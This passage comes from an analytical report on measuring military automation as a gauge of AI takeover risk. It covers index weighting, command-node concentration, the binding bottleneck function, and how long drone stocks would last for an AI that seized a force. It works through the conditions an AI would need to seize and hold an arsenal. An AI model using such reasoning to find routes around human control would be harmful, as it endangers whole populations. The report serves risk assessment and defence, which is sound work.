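Platforms are the easiest to count, since procurement records list them, but the score jumps whenever an army buys a lot of cheap drones. Engagements show what a force does in practice, and Fedorov's figure of 95 percent of strikes in Ukraine is an engagement measure. This measure leaves out reserves, so a bomber fleet that never flies a mission adds nothing to the denominator, though its crews could still resist a takeover. A firepower measure includes the reserve, but measuring firepower by weight undervalues accuracy, because 2 kg of explosive on a rocket launcher's engine may achieve more than 200 kg in the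 field beside it.

Decisive force comes closest to what an AI would need to take over an existing arsenal. Unlike the other three denominators, it compares the automated part of the force with the crewed part that could fight back. But it is the only one of the four that nobody can look up. The 3,000 in the example would have to come from a war game or an expert's judgment, and another expert might put it at 800, in which case Force A's drones would already be enough.

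The best compromise is probably to score autonomy by engagements, as in Force A's 0.8, and to publish an estimate of decisive force next to it. The analyst has to use the same method for every force. Otherwise an army that buys cheap drones could look more automated than its rival only because the analyst counted platforms for that army and explosives for the rival.

Shares also remove the effect of size, which the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) recommends for fair comparisons between large and small countries. But size matters for takeover risk. A tiny state with a fully automated army would score 1.0, yet an AI that seized that army might be unable to hold off neighbouring countries.

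### How few nodes control a decisive share

Torges is concerned about control passing to fewer people, which a share can also hide. A node here is any point in the chain of command that receives orders and passes on more detailed ones. In the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs a few drones in place of wingmen who could have questioned an order. If a lead drone then replaces that aircraft's crew, and machines replace the nodes above it, one person is eventually left at the top of a network that carries out every order.

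The danger begins well before that point. Torges argues that risk depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force, and that by default the number of nodes falls each time a person leaves the chain.

Integration, the share of a force that someone could reach through one network, does not measure how many nodes an attacker would have to compromise to control a decisive part of the force. Two versions of Force A could both have its integration score of 0.7. In the first, one headquarters node can give orders to the whole 70 percent. In the second, seven regional nodes share a network, but each commands only 10 percent of the force and none can give orders to another's units. If control of 40 percent of the force is decisive, an attacker has to compromise one node in the first version and four in the second.

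Suppose the attacker has a 0.1 chance of compromising any given node, independently of the others. The chance of gaining a decisive share is 0.1 in the first version. In the second, where the attacker tries all seven nodes and needs at least four, it is about 0.003. The two versions have equal integration scores, even though the attacker is more than thirty times as likely to succeed in the first.

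Independence matters here, as it did for the steps of a takeover. If all seven nodes run the same software and a single flaw can compromise them all, the chance returns to 0.1. This is why Torges wants militaries to avoid shared vulnerabilities. An organization chart may also leave out the most important nodes. For example, a contractor who can update the software on all seven regional systems may have more power over them than any of their commanders.

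An analyst can deal with this by reporting, alongside integration, the smallest number of nodes that together control a decisive share. This number would be 1 for the first version of Force A and 4 for the second.

### Current readings and their units

Evidence about real forces is seldom reported as a share, and for autonomy it is often a list of systems. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (May 2025) gives named examples of AI systems for real-time targeting or coordination that militaries have demonstrated or deployed in the air, on land, at sea and in command. The list shows that such systems exist, but not how much of the fighting they do.

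Evidence on control released may be given as a pace, which reveals little about how much control the military released unless the number of reviewers is also known. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in the war with Iran, US Central Command used the AI model Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. At 1,000 targets a day, one officer reviewing them around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each, while a hundred working in parallel could have given each more than two hours.

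Even a complete log of approvals could overstate human control. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that picked bombing targets. A log would record each of those decisions as human approval, so the score for control released would be too low.

The evidence for sustainment concerns software. *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that nearly 200 AI agents were running autonomously at the US military's logistics agency in September 2026. The following month, an official described an Army maintenance tool as a way to take "cognitive and administrative burden" off soldiers (Federal News Network, *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance*, 2026). Software can order a spare part, but someone still has to fit it,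 so neither fact would justify a high score for sustainment.

The evidence on integration is the number of advanced-AI vendors authorized for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks, which the Pentagon raised from one to eight on 1 May 2026, as Kane and Chaudhry report. The increase could mean that AI will reach more of the force through those networks. It could also make the force safer, if a flaw in one company's model no longer affects everything.

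Searches in December 2026 found no dated reading for production. A useful reading would be the hours of human labour used to make every thousand shells, reported each year for the same type of shell.

### Fixed end points

Turning a reading such as labour hours into a score from 0 to 1 requires a decision about what counts as 0 and what counts as 1. The usual formula, known as min-max normalisation, is

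score = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

UNDP sets the minimum life expectancy at 20 years, because no country had a lower figure in the twentieth century, and the maximum at 85. Benin's life expectancy of 60.8 years therefore scores (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.628.

Some military readings must be reversed, since fewer workers means more automation. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* puts this step before the rescaling. The shell factory in the earlier example once needed 400 workers on a shift and now needs 20. An analyst could assign a score of 0 to 400 workers and 1 to no workers. The factory then scores (400 − 20) / 400 = 0.95, provided it still makes the same number of shells.

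Using the lowest and highest values in the data as the end points can go wrong, as Force A and Force B show.

| End points for each measure | Average for Force A | Average for Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lowest and highest of the two forces | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The same, after adding a third force that scores 0 on everything | 0.72 | 0.81 |

With only two forces, the one with the higher value on a measure scores 1 and the other scores 0, however small the gap. Force A leads on three of the five measures, so its overall score is 0.60 and Force B's is 0.40. Adding a third army with no automation puts Force B ahead, although neither Force A nor Force B has changed.

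Welsch warns that taking end points from the data makes an index unsuitable for comparisons over time, because new observations can move the end points. Fixed end points solve this, but Welsch adds that choosing them is always somewhat arbitrary. Countries can also pass a fixed maximum. Life expectancy in Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino has passed UNDP's maximum of 85 years, and in 2023 nine countries were above its income ceiling of $75,000, beyond which more income no longer raises the score.

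For most of the five measures, "machines do none of the work" and "machines do all of it" are natural end points that no military can go beyond. An end point such as "as automated as the best factory of 2026" would probably be out of date within a few years.

### Missing and secret data

Armies keep much of this information secret, and what they hide is unlikely to be a random sample. The OECD handbook gives the example of rich households being less likely to report their income. It warns that no statistical test can detect this pattern, and that most methods for filling in missing data assume it is absent.

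Silence can also be hard to interpret. The Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed the deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status. An outsider cannot tell from that silence whether the projects are failing or going well in secret.

The simplest way to fill a gap is to use the average of the force's other scores. The statisticians Dempster and Rubin, quoted in the OECD handbook, called the idea of filling in missing data "both seductive and dangerous". Suppose Force A's sustainment score were missing. Its other four scores average 0.6, so the analyst would enter 0.6 where the true figure is 0.1, and the overall average would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The error is large because Force A has automated its fighting and neglected its repair shops, an imbalance the analyst needed to find.

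An uncertain score is better reported as a range. Suppose outsiders can establish only that Force A's production score is between 0.1 and 0.5 and its sustainment score is between 0.05 and 0.4. Force A's average is then 0.47 if both scores are at their lowest and 0.62 if both are at their highest. Force B's average of 0.5 falls inside this range, so the analyst cannot say which force has the higher average. Both of Force A's scores could easily be high together, since a secret robotics programme might supply both factories and repair depots. If outsiders know nothing about a measure, its range is 0 to 1, which alone widens the range of the average by 0.2.

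The spread between denominators needs separate treatment. In the earlier example, Force A's autonomy ranged from 0.08 to 0.90 depending on the denominator, even though the analyst knew exactly how many weapons it had and how much each could deliver. Better intelligence would narrow the ranges for production and sustainment, but it would not settle whether to count drones or explosives.

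## Weighting the measures

An analyst who wants to combine the measures' scores into a single number must decide how much each score counts. The usual method is a weighted average, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, with the weights summing to 1. The weights determine how large a gain in one measure makes up for a loss in another, though many people read them as statements of each measure's importance.

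### Weights as rates of exchange

Suppose autonomy has a weight of 0.3 and sustainment a weight of 0.1. If a force's autonomy score rises by 0.1, its weighted average rises by 0.03, and a fall of 0.3 in its sustainment score cancels that gain. The weights therefore treat automating a tenth of the fighting as worth the same as automating three tenths of the fuelling and repair. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) uses this reading of weights to work out what the makers of an index must believe about its parts, even if they never say so.

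The table applies three sets of weights to the two invented forces. The weights are in the order autonomy, control released, production, sustainment, integration.

| Weights | Force A | Force B | Fall in sustainment that a 0.1 rise in autonomy makes up for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

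Force B scores 0.50 whatever the weights, because all five of its scores are 0.5. Force A scores higher than Force B when the weights favour fighting and lower when they favour supply.

Either of the unequal sets is defensible. If an AI could win with captured drones in three days, it would hardly matter that people do nearly all of Force A's repairs, and the second row is about right. If the fight would last a year, the third row is closer. Much of the disagreement about weights may therefore be about the route to takeover and how long it would take. Equal weights can hide this, because an analyst who thinks the short and long fights equally likely and averages the two unequal sets gets exactly 0.2 for every measure, which gives Force A a score of 0.50 that doesn't describe either fight.

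The exchange rate also depends on the end points of each scale. Suppose the analyst had given a sustainment score of 1 to any force whose machines do at least half of the supply and repair work, instead of all of it. Force A's machines do a tenth, so its score would be 0.2 instead of 0.1. Each percentage point of that work would count twice as much, even with the same weight. Whoever chooses the weight for sustainment therefore has to know what scores of 0 and 1 stand for.

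### Equal weights, statistics and expert panels

Equal weights are easy to explain and protect an analyst from being accused of tuning them to get a particular answer. But the result depends on how the analyst divides up the subject. If an analyst split sustainment into fuelling, arming, repair and transport, each with a score of 0.1 for Force A, the force's average over eight measures would be 0.35. If the analyst instead split autonomy into finding, choosing and striking targets, each with a score of 0.8, the average over seven measures would be 0.59. Force B would stay at 0.50 both times, so the choice of list would determine which force scored higher.

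Another option is to set the weights statistically. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the scores of different forces as far apart as possible, without needing a panel or anyone's opinion about armies. But a measure that varies a lot between armies may have little to do with danger. If people still do almost all the repair work in every army, the sustainment scores will be close together and this method will give them very little weight, although repair may be what keeps those armies safe. Paruolo and colleagues add that such weights are hard to interpret and explain, and mention an index of product market regulation whose makers gave up the method for something simpler.

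Experts can consider factors that the spread of the data doesn't show. In a common method called budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the measures. But this encourages experts to think about how important each measure is, rather than how it trades off against the others. An expert might give sustainment 30 points because armies cannot fight without fuel, without considering the trade-off this implies between sustainment and autonomy.

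It would be better to ask experts how much of the supply and repair work would have to go back to people to leave the danger unchanged if machines took over another tenth of the fighting. An expert who answers "three tenths" has set the ratio of autonomy to sustainment at 3 to 1. Suppose the same expert puts control released at 3 to 1 against sustainment, integration at 2 to 1 and production at 1 to 1. The five numbers 3, 3, 1, 1 and 2 add up to 10, so dividing each by 10 gives the weights in the second row of the table. Four answers fix all five weights, so a fifth question can check whether the answers are consistent. If this expert also said that autonomy and production trade off one for one, the answers would contradict each other, since the first four imply 3 to 1.

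Experts can be consistent in how they weight the measures and still be wrong. A drone engineer and a logistics officer would probably choose quite different weights, so the choice of panel may determine the result. Neither has seen an AI takeover, so they haven't had the chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Double counting

The measures of weapon autonomy and of control released to weapons will probably rise together, because an army that buys weapons able to fight without human help has a reason to let them do so. If they do, an index that includes both measures can give the pair more influence than their weights suggest.

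Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university dean who grades staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, each with a weight of one third. All three scores have the same spread. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and neither has any correlation with publications. The square of the correlation between a measure and the overall grade shows how much of the variation in grades that measure could account for by itself. For publications this is

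1 / (3 + 2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.227,

and for teaching, as for administration, it is

(1 + 0.7)² / (3 + 2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.657.

Teaching has nearly three times the influence of publications, although the dean gave them equal weights. Equal weights would also give the five military measures unequal influence if all five had equal spread, autonomy and control released had a correlation of 0.7, and the other three were uncorrelated with any other measure. The influence would be 0.45 each for autonomy and control released, and 0.16 for each of the others.

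Autonomy and control released are separate conditions for an AI to take the existing arsenal. If an arms race raises both, the force has become more dangerous in two ways, and the index should count both. Counting both is a mistake if the analyst has scored one fact twice, for example by using the same log of unapproved drone strikes for each measure. The two scores are correlated in either case, so the analyst has to check where they came from.

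If the two scores rest on the same evidence, the simplest remedy is to merge them. Force A's 0.8 and 0.7 become a single score of 0.75, and its average across the four remaining measures is 0.44, which puts Force B ahead.

Unequal spread can distort a measure's influence even more than correlation does. In another version of the dean's problem, the three scores are unrelated, but publications have seven times the variance of the other two. Publications then account for 0.778 of the variation in grades, and teaching and administration for 0.016 each. Fixed end points leave these differences in spread in place. Rescaling every measure to the same spread would remove them, but would bring back the problem of a scale that changes with the data.

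Paruolo and colleagues looked for such gaps in six published indices. They defined a measure's influence as the average fall in the index's variance if that measure were held fixed. In the 2009 Human Development Index, income had three times the weight of school enrolment, yet their influence was almost the same, at 84 and 81 percent. The index's four indicators all ranked countries in much the same way, which made the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two parts with equal weights had influences of 67 and 9 percent. Changing the weights often cannot fix this. Four of the five indices that used a weighted average would have needed some negative weights to give each part its declared influence.

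The influence figures depend on which countries are in the index as well as on its formula. If every army in a comparison had the same integration score, integration would have no influence on their ranking, but it might still greatly affect the danger from each. An analyst needs the exchange rates to judge whether a formula makes sense for one force, and the influence figures to see which measures most affect a ranking.

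### Weights fitted to outcomes

The most convincing way to set weights is to see which ones predict what happens. Researchers who study war have tried this with the Composite Index of National Capability, a standard measure of a country's power. The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. The index takes a country's share of the world total for each component and averages the six shares, so a country can make up for losing 1 percent of the world's military spending by gaining 1 percent of the world's city dwellers.

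Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the capability ratio, which compares two countries' scores on this index, predicts the outcomes of their militarized disputes. It did barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a replacement from the same data, which treats the six components as separate predictors and estimates the probability that one country would win if the two fought. This score predicted outcomes better by an order of magnitude.

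Since the data were the same, the old index must have predicted poorly largely because of how it combined them. Better weights may not fully explain the improvement, because machine learning can also find patterns that no weighted average could capture. And a tenfold improvement on an index barely better than guessing may still leave many disputes unpredicted.

Changing the score also changed research results. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues, they reached a different conclusion, that conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangement was much stronger. They also reran 18 other analyses that used power as a control variable. The new score usually improved the fit, both on the data used to build each model and on data held back from it. *The Balance of Power and War* treats the choice of measure as less important,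 because the various measures of power are strongly correlated and switching between them seldom makes a massive difference. Both views could be right, since the measures may agree about most pairs of countries, such as the United States and Belgium, but disagree about evenly matched rivals.

No one can repeat this exercise for takeover, because there has never been one. Suppose an analyst recorded the five scores of 100 armies for ten years and assumed that the chance of takeover was some constant times the weighted average. The outcome column would contain 1,000 zeros. The best-fitting constant would be zero, and every set of weights would then predict the outcomes perfectly. More years without a takeover might help show that the risk is low, but under this model they would never show whether autonomy matters more than repair.

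An analyst could fit the weights to something that does happen, such as coups, intrusions into military networks or the results of war games, but each is a poor substitute for a takeover. Weights fitted to coups would probably undervalue production and sustainment, which matter less in a coup than in a takeover. An intrusion shows that someone got into a network, which is only one of the conditions for taking an arsenal. War games can include an AI opponent, but the weights would then partly reproduce the designers' assumptions about it. Scholars used the capability index for decades before this test showed how poorly it predicted outcomes, even though plenty of outcomes had been recorded. Bad takeover weights could stay in use much longer because there are no recorded takeovers to test them against.

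Combat modellers found a different problem with fixed weights, because a weapon's value depends on what accompanies it. Situational force scoring, which Allen described for RAND in 1992, changed the weights of weapons when supporting arms were missing. Automation weights could be adjusted in a similar way. Under an invented rule, autonomy keeps its weight of 0.2 only if sustainment is at least 0.5. Below that level, the weight shrinks in proportion, and the other measures do not gain what it loses. Force A's sustainment is 0.1, a fifth of the required level, so its autonomy weight falls to 0.04 and its total falls from 0.50 to 0.37. Force B just meets the condition and stays at 0.50. The rate of exchange is no longer constant under this rule, because extra autonomy is worth little to a force that cannot refuel its drones.

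### The default weights in two AI indices

Recent AI indices have relied mainly on judgment because they have no outcomes to fit. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow et al., 2025) scores 29 kinds of AI failure, such as personal data leaks and training data poisoning. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams et al., 2026) scores 135 countries on how they govern AI.

| | CORTEX | Global Index on Responsible AI |
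|---|---|---|
| Default weights | Likelihood and impact 0.35; context 0.15; governance 0.15; remaining risk after safeguards 0.15; technical exposure 0.10; deployment environment 0.10 | AI policy 0.6; enabling conditions 0.3; civil society engagement 0.1 |
| Where they come from | The designers' judgment of what suits a public-facing, general-purpose system | A 100-point exercise among the core team for the first edition, later adapted |
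| Main reason given | Severity should dominate, with room for control failures and regulatory scrutiny | Government policy is the main driver of responsible AI |
| Tests with other weights | Left to future work | Equal weights and random weights |

The reasons for CORTEX's weights justify their order better than their size. It makes sense to give severity the largest weight, but the same argument would support 0.30 or 0.50. Muhammad and colleagues ran simulations that varied the likelihood, impact and other inputs but kept the weights fixed, so the resulting spread doesn't include uncertainty about the weights.

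In their main ranking, most of the weights also have no effect. All 29 failures receive the same five values for context, governance, technical exposure, environment and remaining risk, because the example concerns one type of system. Together these add

0.15 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.60 ≈ 0.438

to every score. Only likelihood and impact differ between failures, so they decide the whole order with 35 percent of the weight. The other 65 percent would matter in a comparison between, say, a hospital's diagnostic tool and a chatbot.

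CORTEX gives a higher governance score, and therefore a higher risk score, to systems under stricter oversight, including those whose developers have audited safety policies. Governance and remaining risk have equal weights, so if an organization introduced audits that raised its governance score by 0.1 and lowered its remaining risk by 0.1, its risk score wouldn't change. Treating heavy regulation as a sign of high stakes makes some sense, but the result would surprise a user who expected good governance to lower the score.

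In the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, the team allotted points for relevance to responsible AI, relevance to policy, and the reliability of the data. Government frameworks and actions received 80 percent of the weight and non-state actors 20 percent. Adeleke and colleagues kept the emphasis on government when they reorganized the index for 2026. Under the present weights, a 10-point gain in AI policy offsets a 60-point loss in civil society engagement.

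Civil society has a low weight partly because its data are patchy, and the team hopes to raise the weight as the data improve. Lowering a weight for this reason is a reasonable way to keep noise out of a ranking of countries, but it would be dangerous in an index of takeover risk. Production and sustainment have the weakest public evidence. If an analyst cut their weights to 0.1 for that reason and moved the difference to autonomy and control released, Force A's score would rise from 0.50 to 0.62, and the index would treat supply as a minor obstacle only because armies disclose little about it. It is better to set the weights by the exchange rate and show the poor data as a wide range for the score.

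The index also shows how weights can arise by accident. Within each part, the weight is split equally between indicators, but some parts have more indicators than others. Cybersecurity is one of five indicators in its part and gets 1.2 percent of the overall weight. Compliance with labour rights is one of two and gets 3 percent, so it counts two and a half times as much as cybersecurity, possibly without anyone having decided that it should.

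Adeleke and colleagues tested the ranking's robustness by recalculating it with different weights and ways of rescaling the data, and they published a range of ranks for each country. Norway comes first throughout. Ukraine is 44th, with a range from 26th to 49th, and South Africa is 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th. The ranges exclude each country's most extreme results and every version that used geometric averages, which limit how far a strength in one measure can make up for a weakness in another. Those versions changed the ranking more than most of the others, so the published ranges understate how much the ranking depends on the method.

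### Counting how often the ranking changes

An analyst can use a similar test on military data, starting by writing the exchange rates in words. For the second set of weights in the opening table, one exchange rate would be: "We treat a 10-point rise in the share of fighting that machines can do as offsetting a 30-point fall in the share of supply and repair work they do." A logistics officer can argue with that sentence much more easily than with "sustainment: 0.1". If experts reject it, the analyst should change the weights before calculating anything.

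The next step is to vary the weights over a stated range. Let each weight lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, so that it can move 10 points either side of an equal share, with the total fixed at 1. Force A then scores between 0.38 and 0.62, and the two unequal sets in the opening table are the extremes. Force A is ahead whenever

0.3 × autonomy weight + 0.2 × control weight + 0.2 × integration weight

is greater than

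0.3 × production weight + 0.4 × sustainment weight.

The numbers are the gaps between Force A's scores and Force B's 0.5. For every set of weights in the range that puts Force A ahead, a mirror-image set puts Force B ahead by the same amount. Each force therefore leads in exactly half of the weightings in the range, and the analyst should report that the order depends entirely on the weights. If Force B scored 0.65 on all five measures instead, no weighting in the range would put Force A first, and the analyst could rank the two with some confidence.

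The report has to state the range of weights as well as the count. If the weights can take any values from 0 to 1 that sum to 1, Force A leads in about 52 percent of cases. Such a count treats all the weightings in the range as equally reasonable, including some that an expert would reject at once, so it is not the probability that Force A is more dangerous. For a long list of armies, a range of ranks for each army is easier to read than a count for every pair.

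It also helps to vary the weights and the uncertain scores together. The earlier ranges for Force A's secret scores were 0.1 to 0.5 for production and 0.05 to 0.4 for sustainment. With the weights that favour fighting, Force A's average runs from about 0.61 to 0.68, so it stays ahead of Force B anywhere within those ranges. With the weights that favour supply, it runs from about 0.34 to 0.56, and either force could be ahead. Better intelligence about factories and repair depots could therefore settle which force ranks higher for someone who expects a long war, but it wouldn't change the ranking for someone who expects a short one.

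## Finding the function that still holds the danger back

A weighted average lets a high score make up for a low one at a constant rate. This is an odd assumption for Force A, whose drones could do most of the fighting but would soon stop flying if nobody refuelled or repaired them. An AI that took over such a force might be limited less by the force's average score than by the one function it could not perform.

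The binding bottleneck is the function whose remaining need for people most limits what an AI could do with the force. Automating it would therefore raise the danger most. If the function is integration, those people are the commanders who each control a separate part of the force. The bottleneck is often the function with the lowest automation score, but not always, because an AI's plan may not need that function.

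### How far one score can make up for another

The average belongs to a family of combining rules known as power means. If x stands for the scores and w for their weights, which sum to 1, the combined score M is

M = (sum of w × x^r)^(1/r).

An analyst raises each score to the power r, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/r to return to the original scale. The value of r sets how easily a high score can make up for a low one. At r = 1 the formula gives the ordinary weighted average, and as r falls, low scores pull the result down more.

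At r = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean. For Force A with equal weights, the reciprocals of the five scores average 3.82, so the harmonic mean is 1 / 3.82 = 0.26. The formula is undefined at r = 0, but the result approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0. As r falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

The last column of the table shows what Force A's autonomy score, currently 0.80, would have to be to keep the total unchanged if the sustainment score fell from 0.10 to 0.09. All scores are invented.

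| Rule | r | Force A | Force B | Autonomy needed to offset the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Geometric mean | 0 (limit) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.26 | 0.50 | Impossible, even at 1.0 |
| Minimum | −∞ (limit) | 0.10 | 0.50 | Impossible, even at 1.0 |

Force B gets 0.50 under every rule because its five scores are equal. Force A ties with it at r = 1, scores lower when r is below 1, and scores higher when r is above 1 (0.58 at r = 2). A value of r above 1 would make sense only if one highly automated function were dangerous almost regardless of the others.

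Economists use the same formula to describe how readily a firm can replace workers with machines, and they can estimate r from what firms do. Nobody can estimate r for takeover, so an analyst has to assume it. Picking the minimum assumes that nothing can replace a missing mechanic, while picking the average assumes that more drones can.

### Seizing power and keeping it

Suppose an AI takes the existing arsenal and can win within hours, using weapons that crews have already loaded. It needs autonomy, control released and integration, on which Force A averages 0.73 and Force B 0.50. Force A's three scores are so close together that no single function stands out as a bottleneck and the combining rule hardly matters. Its geometric and harmonic means are also 0.73, and its minimum is 0.70.

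Holding power by force for years also requires weapons production and repair. With all five scores included, Force A scores between 0.10 and 0.50, depending on the rule, and sustainment is the bottleneck under every rule in the table except the average. Force A is therefore more dangerous than the other force in the first few hours but, for any r below 1, less dangerous in a long war.

The war with Iran is good evidence that firepower alone may not bring control of a country. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed again there, even with AI's help. Steckler cites an official's account that AI sped up American targeting from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with image recognition, and then to 5,000 with the language model Claude, but finds that the US still struggled to get favourable results from the bombardment. An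 AI turning a country's own force against its government would start from a better position than the US did in Iran, with access to that government's networks and perhaps its bases. The war gives little indication of how much more than firepower such an AI would need.

### How long a force can run on its stocks

Between a seizure that takes hours and a war that lasts years, the outcome may depend on how much the force has in store. A simple estimate is

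days of supply = stock / (daily use − daily output without people).

Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler. Suppose Force A would use drones at the same rate and has a stock of 180,000 (an invented figure). The table shows how long the stock would last if all the factory workers stopped working.

| Share of daily use that machines can make unaided | Days until the stock runs out |
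|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 200 |
| 1.0 | Never |

Automating the first half of production adds 20 days, and going from 50% to 90% adds another 160. Force A's production score of 0.2 means that machines do a fifth of the work. That doesn't guarantee even the five extra days in the second row, because such a factory may make no drones without its workers.

The estimate also assumes that somebody prepares the drones for flight. If only 5,000 of the 180,000 were charged and armed in launchers that open on command, they would last about 13 hours at 9,000 a day. If the machines that do a tenth of Force A's sustainment could then prepare a tenth of the usual number, the force would drop to 900 drones a day, with most of its stock still in the warehouse.

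Spare parts raise the same problem. A representative of an American defense company told Steckler that the catapults used for larger drones in Ukraine reliably break after about 20 launches. If Force A had 500 catapults and launched 1,000 such drones a day, it would run out of working catapults in 500 × 20 / 1,000 = 10 days. Enough parts to repair each catapult twice would extend that to 30 days, but only if someone installed them.

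An analyst should compare these times with how long people could resist. Thirteen hours of full-scale attacks might be enough against a government with no other forces near the capital, but far too short against a country with crewed army units spread across it. An AI could also make its drones last longer by using fewer each day.

### Raising each score in turn

To find the bottleneck, an analyst can raise each score by 0.1 in turn, leaving the others unchanged, and recalculate the total. The table shows how much the total increases each time for Force A, using all five measures and equal weights.

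| Score raised by 0.1 | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Control released | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Production | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Sustainment | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.100 |
| Integration | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0 |

The average cannot identify a bottleneck, because with equal weights every row shows the same increase, and with unequal weights the largest increase always comes from the measure with the largest weight, regardless of the state of the force. The other three rules all identify sustainment as the bottleneck.

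Once an army relieves one bottleneck, another function becomes the bottleneck. If Force A bought enough repair robots to raise sustainment to 0.3, production would have the lowest score. Raising production by 0.1 would then increase the geometric mean by 0.040, while raising sustainment by another 0.1 would increase it by only 0.028. A finding that mechanics keep Force A safe could therefore be out of date within a few years. Generals also look for bottlenecks, and if a shortage of mechanics limits how many drones can fly, they have a strong reason to automate repair, the work whose dependence on people would most hinder an AI.

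The test can miss a bottleneck when scores are tied. Under the minimum rule, raising any one of Force B's scores changes nothing, because the other four are still 0.5. Raising all five would lift the total to 0.6. Raising scores in pairs and larger groups as well can reveal these bottlenecks.

Some measures are also harder to raise by 0.1 than others. Automating another tenth of all repair work might take a decade of work in robotics, while a minister could hand over another tenth of the control over weapons by signing an order. An analyst needs to know both which increase would add most to the danger and which is likely to come soon.

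### The case for each candidate

Human approval is the check most people think of first. In 2024 the United States and China jointly declared that AI systems should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons. Keating traces this position to the belief that people, despite their flaws, should make the final decision. Steckler expects human decision-makers to keep limiting how many missions autonomous systems carry out. American pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to attack in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

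But those waits came from rules, which commanders can change. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", wording that Steckler calls deliberately loose. Approval can also become a formality. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI might select targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Control released may well be the bottleneck today, but it is the easiest of the four candidates to remove.

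The argument for production is that factories are hard to build quickly. Steckler thinks the worst industrial shortages would outlast even the start of a total war, since the United States relies on China for batteries, rare earth minerals and many basic chips. Production matters most to an AI that wants no people left. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, such an AI would need robotic infrastructure that works independently of humans.

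Stocks are one reason to doubt that production is the bottleneck, since an AI that wins in a day can use existing weapons and needs no factories. Another is that robots might expand industry very quickly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites work by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. Solar panels are much simpler than missiles, and the calculation assumes abundant robots, which an AI facing a production bottleneck would lack. Even so, the result suggests that production could stop being an obstacle soon after capable robots become common.

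Sustainment is one candidate. Austin Gray, an executive at a company that builds uncrewed ships, asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into the engine's air intake. Sailors on a crewed ship would clean it out and repair any damage, but there is no equally obvious solution when no one is aboard. Large drone fleets would also need a system for storing and moving huge numbers of batteries in harsh conditions, and Steckler writes that this does not yet exist.

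The best objection is that cheap drones don't need repair, because a force can throw them away. Steckler agrees that upkeep is a minor concern for them. But discarded drones have to be replaced, so disposable weapons shift much of the burden from repair to manufacturing. They also still need charging, arming and transport.

The case for integration rests on Torges's concern about command nodes. If control converges on one point, a single misaligned system could turn a decisive share of the force. Separate networks offer less protection if they all run the same AI model, because its copies might act together without communicating, and the integration score doesn't capture this risk.

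Integration may also fall as autonomy rises. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and pilots. Steckler describes getting around this by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable or by letting it navigate and make decisions on board. Either would make the drone harder for a distant AI to take over in flight, although an AI could still corrupt its software before launch.

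Of the four functions, integration seems the most likely to be holding back a quick seizure, because an AI cannot use weapons it cannot reach, and connecting them takes more than an order. For a long war, the most likely seems to be sustainment, because stockpiles can replace factory output for a while, but weapons still need loading and repair.

### Which barriers to adoption would also hinder an AI

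Steckler's eight barriers to AI adoption in the US military are useful evidence here, although the study is about the speed of adoption, not takeover. Some of the barriers only cause delay. A committee that holds up the purchase of an autonomous drone for five years gives no protection once the drone is in service. Others concern work that an AI would also need done to take over. The examples in the table are Steckler's, but the last column is a judgment about takeover that isn't in the study.

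| Barrier | Example | Bearing on takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models that fit on small devices do about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Limits an AI, because weapons still need pilots |
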